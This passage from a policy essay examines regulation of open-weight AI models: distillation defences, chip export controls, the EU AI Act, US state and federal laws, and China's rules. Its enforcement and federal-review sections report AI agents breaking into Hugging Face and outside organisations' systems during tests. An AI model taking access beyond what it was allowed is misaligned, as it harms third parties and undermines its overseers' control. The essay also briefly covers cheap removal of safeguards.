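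Hosts also hide the model's reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is valuable to a distiller because it shows the student model how to reach the answer. Claude now gives users a summary instead. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning. Such edits are a common way to extract the hidden reasoning, though developers can also have innocent reasons for them, such as shortening a long conversation to save money.

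Hiding a model's reasoning hurts researchers more than most customers. Lambert mentions prominent early research that built on the visible reasoning of Google's Gemini, which Google then hid, probably because it feared distillation. Researchers can still study the full reasoning of open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

The agencies' advice to alter answers is the most troubling. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) warns that businesses with heavy workloads can produce some of the same signals as distillers. Suppose the hospital checks thousands of prescriptions a day with nearly identical prompts, and the host mistakes it for a distiller. If the host blocks the account, the hospital will notice and complain, but if it quietly makes the answers a little worse, the pharmacist may act on a bad one. A host that used this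 defence could at least alter only the reasoning it displays, not the answer.

None of these measures has stopped the copying. Anthropic found a single network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with new accounts replacing those Anthropic banned. After it shut out nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic moved to another set. Lambert thinks it is close to impossible to fully prevent distillation through a public API. The surest defence is to keep a model away from the public, and Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use. But that also shuts out every honest customer who hasn't been approved.

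### Chips for training and chips for serving

A developer needs chips to train a model and then to serve it (run inference for customers). Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the experiments beforehand also use chips. The number needed for serving depends on how many people use the model. A developer without enough chips for training has to build a weaker model or take longer. If it doesn't have enough for serving, it has to turn customers away.

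Export rules can't easily separate training from inference, because many chips are good at both. Reinforcement learning makes this even harder. Most of its computing is inference, used to generate the model's attempts, so chips sold for serving customers would also help a developer train models.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licence applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips stayed restricted. Chinese companies could still rent computing from data centres in other countries, a gap that the department's November 2026 rule on remote access is meant to narrow.

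The best-known allegation of evasion concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. Quartz (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in July that Moonshot had acquired restricted Blackwell servers in Thailand. Stout describes the same servers as "accessed through Thailand", which could mean that Moonshot only rented time on them. Renting might have been legal at that point, but if Moonshot bought the servers, someone probably broke export law.

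Public evidence on the scale of evasion is thin. Amodei calls smuggling "rampant", and Lambert has heard that Chinese developers get meaningful amounts of computing for training by evading the controls, but he says outsiders can measure very little of it. The computing obtained this way doesn't seem to meet demand. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that Z.AI appealed for help with a computing shortage in February 2026. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after it launched K3.

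### Do chip controls make open weights safer?

In a statement that Anthropic published in July, Amodei argued that China can't build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. By his reasoning, chip controls indirectly hamper the training of models that American law can't reach, including those whose weights Chinese companies publish. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it would also gain from the controls.

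There is good evidence that the chip shortage holds Chinese developers back. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Chinese developers "talk about it all the time".

Distillation offsets part of this. Suppose a developer has a tenth of its rival's computing power, but copying lets it reach the same ability with a quarter of the computing usually needed. Its effective disadvantage shrinks from 10 times to 2.5 times. Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit copying, since distillation at scale takes advanced chips. This is only half right, because the distiller needs its own chips to train on the answers but gets those answers from the American host's chips, using computing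 power that it isn't allowed to buy.

Chip controls may also encourage open-weight releases. Chan points out that a company without enough hardware to serve everyone can still spread its model by releasing the weights for others to run. Stout quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who calls China's open-weight strategy partly "an unintended byproduct of US export controls". Lambert instead says that Chinese developers published their models to win users, attention and feedback. If Chan and Ball are even partly right, the controls make Chinese models weaker but more likely to be open. For a hospital worried about hackers, a slightly weaker model that anyone can download could be worse than a stronger one whose host watches for misuse.

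Restricting only the chips used to serve models would be the worst form of chip control for this purpose, because Chinese developers could still train strong models and would have more reason to let others run them.

The controls may become less effective over time. Stout calls them "expensive speed bumps" that push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers. Rostoum expects them to gain American companies a few years, though she notes that Huawei can still make only a fraction of the advanced chips that American companies can get. Developers also learn to do more with the chips they have. Moonshot says that K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of the same computing as Kimi K2's did.

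Chinese companies released K3 and GLM-5.3 while the controls were in force, but this doesn't prove that the controls failed. Without them, the same models might have come out earlier or been stronger. Chip controls therefore plausibly reduce the danger by delaying models, though no one can say by how long. The case that they improve safety after a model is published is much weaker, because an attacker needs only a few chips for a few days to run it and can rent them in a country the controls don't cover.

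Chip controls on China also do not stop an American or European developer from releasing dangerous weights. Amodei himself says the risk of misuse is the same whether or not an open-weight model comes from China. To address that risk, he relies mainly on the mandatory safety tests that Anthropic has called for.

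## Duties on developers in the EU AI Act and US state laws

Developers train and test a model before anyone can download it or use it through an API, so a law that regulates training and testing can cover both kinds of release. The EU has the most detailed law of this kind. California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower ones, and several bills were before Congress in December 2026.

### What counts as placing a model on the market

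The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret placing a model on the market as first letting people in the EU download it, send it requests through an API, reach it through a cloud service or use it in a chatbot. If people in the EU could use Kimi K3 when Moonshot launched it, Moonshot became its provider then, before it published the weights.

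A developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is still the provider, so Hugging Face does not take on a provider's duties for the models it stores. A company that hosts an unmodified copy of R1 presumably doesn't take on those duties either.

The duties apply wherever the developer is based, but a developer can avoid them by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. According to the European Commission, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider. A Belgian hospital that built its own drug-checking system on such a model could therefore have duties written for AI developers.

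### What the open-source exemption removes

Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on its model. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU.

The Act drops the last three of these duties for some open-weight models. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights, a description of the model's design and information on how to use it. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer may not charge for any of this. The copyright policy and training summary are still required, because published weights reveal little about the training data.

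Many well-known open-weight models fail the licence test. The Commission rejects licences that allow only research, forbid redistribution or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Llama fails because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need a separate agreement with Meta. K3 would almost certainly fail too, because Moonshot requires hosts with over $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms. DeepSeek's licence for R1 has no such limit.

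A developer may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety. It may also check the identity of people who download the model, as long as it does not unfairly discriminate among them, for example by country. It can sell optional services alongside the free weights. If it collects users' personal data for any purpose other than the model's security, the Commission treats the collection as a form of payment.

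The exemption depends on the terms of the licence, which have little to do with how dangerous a model is. Neither K3 nor R1 can be recalled, whatever the licence. The exemption covers only documentation and the duty to appoint a representative. If it covered safety testing, its dependence on licence terms would be a serious flaw.

### Models with systemic risk

An open-source licence does not exempt a model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also classify a model this way on other grounds, including its capabilities.

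Developers must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will. Because they plan their computing in advance, they may have to do this before training ends. They must also test the model (including with deliberate attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards. This is sensible for open weights, because anyone can strip out their safeguards. However, the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise over time. A developer could therefore argue in 2028 that a model as capable as today's best no longer belongs in the category, even if it was just as useful to an attacker.

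The number of training operations is also a crude guide to a model's ability. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens and by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens for V3, the model on which R1 was built. That gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

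Distillation makes training compute a less reliable measure of what a model can do. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains on another model's unpublished answers must count the compute used to generate those answers, including any it discarded, but need not count the far larger amount used to train the other model. The Commission could still classify a capable distilled model as posing a systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice what the model could do, and the developer might have published the weights by then.

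### When a modifier becomes the provider

People usually modify open-weight models after their release. The European Commission treats someone who modifies another company's model as its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification took more than a third as much computing as the original training.

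Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The threshold for a company that modifies the model is a third of that, or 10^25. A company that retrains it with 1.2 × 10^25 operations becomes the provider of the new version. Because the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. Its documentation need cover only the changes. A company that uses 0.9 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold and does not normally become a provider under the guidelines.

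If the company doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, the limit drops to a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If the original developer of this model kept that figure secret, other companies would come under the law with a third as much computing.

Few attackers would come near either threshold. The table assumes that a rented chip costs $5 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

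| Modification | Computing cost | Operations | Share of the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards, at the price reported for GLM-5.3 | $1,200 | 3.5 × 10^20 | 0.0035% |
| Everything a $1 million budget can buy, as in OpenAI's tests | $1 million | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9% |
| Becoming the provider | $35 million | 10^25 | 100% |

The Commission's test for modified models depends on how much training the modifier did, but harmful changes need very little training. The Commission concedes that few modifications meet the test today and says it may change its approach. It also calls the test "indicative", so it could argue that removing a model's safeguards significantly alters its systemic risk, even if doing so took little training. But a criminal who removes them is unlikely to notify anyone.

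The Commission's guidelines make the modifier responsible for very large modifications because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee their effects. This implies that the original developer should foresee small modifications and include them in its risk assessment. In practice, that would mean testing a deliberately modified copy of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

A high threshold also spares ordinary users a provider's duties. If the hospital in the earlier example fine-tuned an open-weight model on its own records, it would not become the model's provider.

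### Duties that are hard to meet after publication

The Commission expects the provider of a model with systemic risk to keep assessing and reducing that risk for as long as people use the model. A developer can do this for a model it hosts, but can do only part of it once it has published the weights.

| Duty | Developer that hosts the model | Developer that has published the weights |
|---|---|---|
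| Test before release | Can do it | Can do it |
| Watch for misuse | Can check its own traffic | Depends on public reports and on what other hosts share |
| Report serious incidents | May find them in its logs | Must hear of them from someone else |
| Correct a fault | Can correct it for all users | Can publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Protect the weights from theft | For the model's whole life | Only until publication |
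| Withdraw the model if the Commission demands it | Can switch it off | Can remove its own copies |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). The code encourages developers of these models to concentrate instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

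Requiring Mistral to read prompts that people type on their own computers would be pointless. But if open-weight developers have fewer duties after release, their duties before release must be stricter to give the same protection. The EU AI Act does not require the Commission's approval before a release, so a developer makes its own assessment and may publish the weights before any official has examined them.

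### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order changes and, in serious cases, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to any company with turnover below €500 million.

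Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This extension covers DeepSeek's R1 but not gpt-oss, which OpenAI published three days after the cutoff.

The office started with few people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff a week before the office gained its powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work.

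The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and the number of companies as more than 30. The requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

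The hardest cases so far concern hosted models. During tests in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "it is high time for these providers to get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he also said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

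The AI Office decided that OpenAI and Anthropic had not volunteered enough information about the incidents and sent them further requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

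Legal experts doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. The Commission can answer that it counts a model's life from the start of its main training run and expects developers of the riskiest models to manage risk throughout. Whether the duties cover internal testing also matters for open weights. If they do, the Commission can act on a dangerous model while its developer still has the only copy, whereas waiting until the model reaches the market may be too late.

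Fining a Chinese developer would be harder than fining OpenAI. Moonshot probably does not qualify for the exemption, so it would need a representative in the EU for K3. The representative would give the Commission someone to contact but would not guarantee that Moonshot paid a fine. Berlin's data protection commissioner decided against fining DeepSeek for a similar reason.

The EU amended the Act in 2026, delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The amendment did not postpone the AI Office's new powers. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, but by March 2026 only eight member states had named their main contact to the Commission.

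The amendments also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Regulators can use it against a company that sells an app for making such images, but will find it much harder to enforce against someone who fine-tunes an open image model at home.

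### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarise their assessment when they release a new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report serious risks.

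SB 53 covers open-weight models but has no special rule for them. It defines deploying a model as making it available for others to use, modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. The framework the law requires must describe how the company secures its weights until it publishes them. California has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule. Later fine-tuning counts towards the 10^26-operation threshold, but the law does not make clear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model must also count the original training.

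New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same $500 million revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, reported that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and can be penalized up to $1 million for a first violation. The shorter deadline helps most when the developer is also the host and can find an incident in its own logs.

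Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require them. An outside auditor can catch a company that ignores its own published framework. But an annual audit may come months after a release, and for an open-weight model the findings would then mostly help the next version.

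The revenue threshold is a poor measure of the risks of publishing a model's weights. A company that earns little can still publish a very capable model, since others pay for the computers that run it. Alibaba earns enough to face the fullest duties in California, which counts affiliates' revenue. Smaller Chinese developers may not, although SB 53 still requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to provide a basic report on each new model and to report incidents. A state attorney general would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no American business.

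### The dispute over SB 1047

California almost adopted a stricter law in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely.

Developers of open-weight models objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill to limit the shutdown requirement to models under the developer's control. Opposition continued, and in August 2024 the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that the requirement would discourage people from building on open models that might later be shut down.

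After the amendment, that fear was mostly misplaced, because no one could have used the rule to delete a downloaded copy, however dangerous the model. For hosted models, the rule would have guaranteed an ability that companies generally already have, as Anthropic showed with Fable 5.

Another part of SB 1047 posed a more serious problem for publishers of weights, because it would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from modified versions of their models as well as the originals. Responsibility for a fine-tuned version would have moved to the modifier only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If someone spent $1,200 removing the safeguards, the original developer would still have been answerable for whether it had taken reasonable care. That would have given Meta a strong reason to test modified copies before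 publishing, and perhaps to stop publishing its largest models.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to identify customers who rented enough to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers used. This would have covered some self-hosting that the developer could not see.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, relies on disclosure and has no shutdown requirement.

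### Federal review and the bills in Congress

Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the US federal government access to some models for up to 30 days before release so that it can check for cybersecurity and other national security risks. The order expressly creates no licence requirement. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the reviews are, since the government imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order even though the company had given it early access to Fable 5.

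MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, whether American or foreign. He attributes this partly to lobbying by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, which wanted to prevent restrictions on Chinese models. His best example of the odd result is Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which would be exempt from review because Meta planned to publish its weights. During a cybersecurity test, its hosted predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, got onto the internet through a tester's mistake and altered another company's systems.

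Excluding open-weight models is a mistake, because they are the models for which a review is useful mainly before release. Including them would not have ensured a review of K3, however, because Moonshot could have declined to take part.

Several bills would replace voluntary review with legal powers. In September 2026, according to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three other proposals that would each create a regulator in the same department, arrange for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws, and Congress had not passed any of them by 4 December.

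Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Prior approval suits open weights best, because officials could refuse before the American developer released the weights. It would also let officials delay harmless releases, and they might be more cautious about releases they could not reverse.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could still block a dangerous model, but for open weights it would have to find the danger before publication.

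The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators could examine an open-weight model before its release. Liability is harder to apply after release, because if a company retrains the model and its agent then breaks into a stranger's network, a court would have to decide whether the fault lay in the original weights, the retraining or the agent's permissions. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

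All of these proposals would have limited reach over foreign developers. American evaluators cannot work inside Moonshot's offices without its consent, and if the US government refused to approve a model, the company could still publish it in China. MacCarthy suggests making compliance a condition of access to the American market and enforcing it through cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face. That would give a developer that wants American customers a reason to submit its models for testing, but it would do little about one that publishes its weights anyway, since people could still download them from sites abroad.

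## China's rules for AI services and its debate on publishing weights

American law cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model in China, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that the Chinese government could prevent Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. He infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. China's main rules on generative AI cover chatbots and other services for its own public. Officials began to discuss how widely companies should share the weights themselves only in 2026.

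### Whom the Interim Measures bind

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services with six other agencies in July 2023. The measures took effect that August and bind anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API. They do not apply to companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the mainland public.

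Suppose the hospital in the earlier example were in Shanghai. If it ran R1 on its own servers only for its pharmacists, the Interim Measures would not apply, though privacy law would. If it put the same drug checker into an app for patients, it would probably become a provider.

Providers must train on lawfully obtained data, protect what users type and keep out content the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. If a user breaks the law with the service, the provider must restrict or cut off that user, keep records and report it. Most of these duties are possible only for a provider that hosts the model.

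A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also needs a security assessment and a filing with the CAC. In practice that covers nearly every public chatbot, and companies wait for clearance before they launch. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after months of limited testing. The CAC reported that 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

### One model by two routes

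Suppose a developer in Hangzhou trains a model, offers it as a chatbot in China, and posts the weights for people abroad to download.

| Matter | Chatbot for the mainland public | Weights for download abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Security assessment and filing with the CAC | No filing under the Interim Measures, but export registration since October 2026 if the release involves listed technology |
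| Output | The developer must keep out forbidden content and label AI-made material | Whoever runs the model decides, under local law |
| Misuse | The developer must act against the user and report it | The developer cannot see it |
| Users' data | The developer must protect it | The developer never receives it |
| Faults | The developer must correct the service | The developer can publish a new version |

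The right-hand column is based on the assumption that publishing weights is not itself a service. This is the natural reading, since weights generate nothing until someone runs them, but the Interim Measures do not mention weights. If a company in Beijing downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot on them, it becomes the provider and has to file. A company in Texas that does the same for Americans has no obligations to the CAC. If it opened the chatbot to mainland users, the CAC could have it blocked.

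Developers often use the same model for both routes, so the two are less separate than the table suggests. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that content rules and registration shape any model meant for legal use in China, from the choice of training data to fine-tuning. This may help explain why R1 kept some of its political slant on American servers. Because the host carries out the duty to watch for misuse, foreign users of the weights can inherit some of China's censorship without any of its monitoring.

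Within China, the rules for AI services largely achieve what the government wants. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents using downloaded models, because going online in China involves several layers of identity checks and surveillance, and running the most capable models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware.

The rules give much less protection to a bank in Seoul. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so even if the attacker in the South Korean breaches used DeepSeek's own API from abroad, it is unclear whether DeepSeek had to act.

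### What TC260 asks of developers and platforms

TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published basic security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024. They set numerical thresholds for the security assessment. A provider should drop a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. The chatbot should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second set includes questions about Chinese politics and culture, so a chatbot can't pass by refusing to discuss them.

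The 2024 document also told companies building on someone else's model to choose one that its developer had already filed. A start-up that followed it could not download an unfiled foreign model and offer it to the Chinese public.

These requirements are not law, and the national standard that followed in 2025 is officially voluntary. But providers base their assessments on them when they file, so a company that ignored them would struggle to launch a chatbot. TC260's standard for labelling AI-made content, in force since September 2025, is mandatory, and it too is written for services.

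TC260 offers voluntary guidance for open-weight models in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it updated in September 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, TC260 wants developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about the risks and security duties that come with a downloaded model, and name prohibited uses. The guidance has no filing requirement, so a developer that publishes weights does not have to show anyone that it complied.

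Platforms that share models could enforce some of it by refusing uploads without proper documentation. Keeping the restrictions attached to later versions would be harder. Tse and colleagues note that when people modify a model and upload it again, the original limits on its use often get lost.

### Talks about keeping weights in China

China's Ministry of Commerce began closed-door talks about foreign access to the country's best models in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI took part. The talks covered the companies' unreleased models and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) adds that officials discussed limits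 on both closed and open models.

One idea was to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models but still let them use those models online, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. The Chinese companies hosting the models would then have a chance to catch misuse. But a foreign hospital that wanted a new Chinese model might have to send its prompts to a Chinese company, which would bring back the data problem that led several governments to act against DeepSeek's app.

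Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, guessed on the Trivium China Podcast in July that China might compromise by letting foreigners use a new model online at once but requiring a security assessment or a licence before the developer could publish the weights. She expected trouble if the commerce ministry ran such a system, because it had been slow to license rare-earth exports and knew little about AI safety. Without an agreed definition of a safe model, officials might stop approving releases altogether, as she says happened when China began to require approval for data exports.

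### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a milder draft proposal, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. According to Schaefer, China had used the same catalogue to keep TikTok's owner from transferring the app's technology abroad without approval.

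The commerce ministry's spokesperson (商务部, 2026) said the test was whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and applied it to the main ways of offering a model abroad:

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or online software | Not a technology export |
| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
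| Installation on servers abroad | Export that needs a licence |
| Installation on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence possible |
| Open-source release | Export with an automatic licence |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The Chinese draft treats the transfer of a model as the export and does not restrict hosted use. This is almost the reverse of the American order on Claude Fable 5, which led Anthropic to cut off users of a hosted model. The Chinese approach fits the technology better.

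An automatic licence would hardly slow a release, since the ministry says companies could generally export as soon as they report. But it would give the ministry a record of what developers publish and a procedure it could later tighten for particular models. The ministry would have to tighten it before a model is published, because the draft excludes technology that is already public.

Some entries in the draft could affect open weights more than the automatic licence suggests. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. It would also prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

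A general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can find flaws and write code that exploits them. If its weights counted as prohibited technology, an automatic licence presumably could not help, and Z.AI would have to keep the model in China or remove those abilities. If the entries cover only specialised tools, the draft would do little about the open-weight models that most worry security researchers. The narrower reading fits better with the spokesperson's statements that most of the listed technologies come with specific technical thresholds and that the great majority of AI technology would stay freely exportable.

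The catalogue was only a proposal, open for comment until 15 November, but one part took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026) requires companies to register before they sell listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These requirements suit a sale to a single customer, but a developer that publishes weights worldwide can't say who will download them.

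DeepSeek and MiniMax had nevertheless completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). So registration did not amount to a ban. In December, DeepSeek said it would offer strong models for download only after safety checks, which is closer to the delay that Schaefer had predicted.

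### How firmly Beijing supports open weights

During the talks, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with a call to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also welcomed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had founded the day before. Ferrari (2026) concludes in *The best AI you can own is Chinese* that China's lead in open-weight models had become explicit state policy.

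Webster thinks this reads too much into one line. Xi's next point was that AI must remain secure and controllable, and official support for open source goes back to a 2017 development plan, before today's language models existed. He thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The October draft fits his account better, since it makes open releases easy while prohibiting exports of some technologies altogether.

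State support also explains only part of why Chinese companies publish weights. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the government has mostly created favourable conditions instead of directly subsidising open-weight developers, and that DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct help. Ferrari notes that Alibaba had kept its best models closed since late 2025 and began publishing them again days after Xi's speech. But according to Webster, Alibaba also began to seek a share of the revenue from outside hosts, so it had a commercial reason to publish them.

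The government benefits from openness too. Webster points out that open-weight releases spread Chinese technology abroad and undercut expensive American models. He expects officials to step in only if they see a security risk that they cannot reduce in other ways and that outweighs these gains. A cyberattack on China could persuade them, as could a disaster elsewhere blamed on a Chinese model, or proof that a model had helped someone design a pathogen. Even then, they might require developers to filter training data before they banned publication.

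Chinese officials may also believe that they have time, because Chinese open-weight models trail the best American ones and new dangers should appear in American models first. That gives Beijing a useful warning only if someone recognises the danger before a Chinese developer publishes a model with the same ability.

In his July speech Xi also said that China would keep improving its laws and regulations on AI. On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer took the speech as a sign that domestic regulation would increase sharply. A new law could cover the publication of weights, which the Interim Measures do not. Or it could only turn the existing duties of chatbot providers into a permanent statute, which would leave the export catalogue as the government's main formal means of stopping a release.

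## The case for regulating hosting and data instead of publication

Neither the United States nor China has banned the publication of model weights outright, and many companies and commentators think no government should. They argue that the law should instead regulate servers, the companies that run them, chips, training data and the handling of customers' data. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* similarly argues that policymakers who focus on chips neglect the systems that connect AI to the outside world, such as cloud services, APIs and identity systems.

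### Weights are not a recipe

A cook following a recipe still needs ingredients, time and some skill. Weights are the finished result of training, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses the word "recipe" more accurately in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, where it means things like training code and data documentation, which some developers release along with the weights. Open-weight releases usually leave these out, as James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI complains in *Open Weight Models Aren’t Enough*.

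Anyone can copy published weights for free and run them. Controls on training data and chips can delay the first copy of a model, but running later copies requires neither the training data nor thousands of chips. Using a model also takes less skill than following a recipe for explosives. It is easy to make a mistake with a recipe, but a model can correct its user's mistakes or, as an agent, do much of the work itself.

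The comparison with kitchens is better, but it also shows a problem with exempting self-hosting. Food inspectors visit restaurants but not home kitchens, partly because a bad dinner at home makes only a few people ill. Self-hosting a model is like cooking at home, except that a person who does it can use the model to attack a bank in another country.

### The argument and who holds it

Without the analogy, the argument has five premises:

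1. Harm arises when someone uses a model, not when someone publishes it.
2. No one can recall published weights, so a ban binds mainly people who obey the law.
3. Governments can identify hosts and users and hold them responsible.
4. The risk to users' data depends on where a model runs.
5. Openness brings competition, privacy and better defence, and a ban would sacrifice them.

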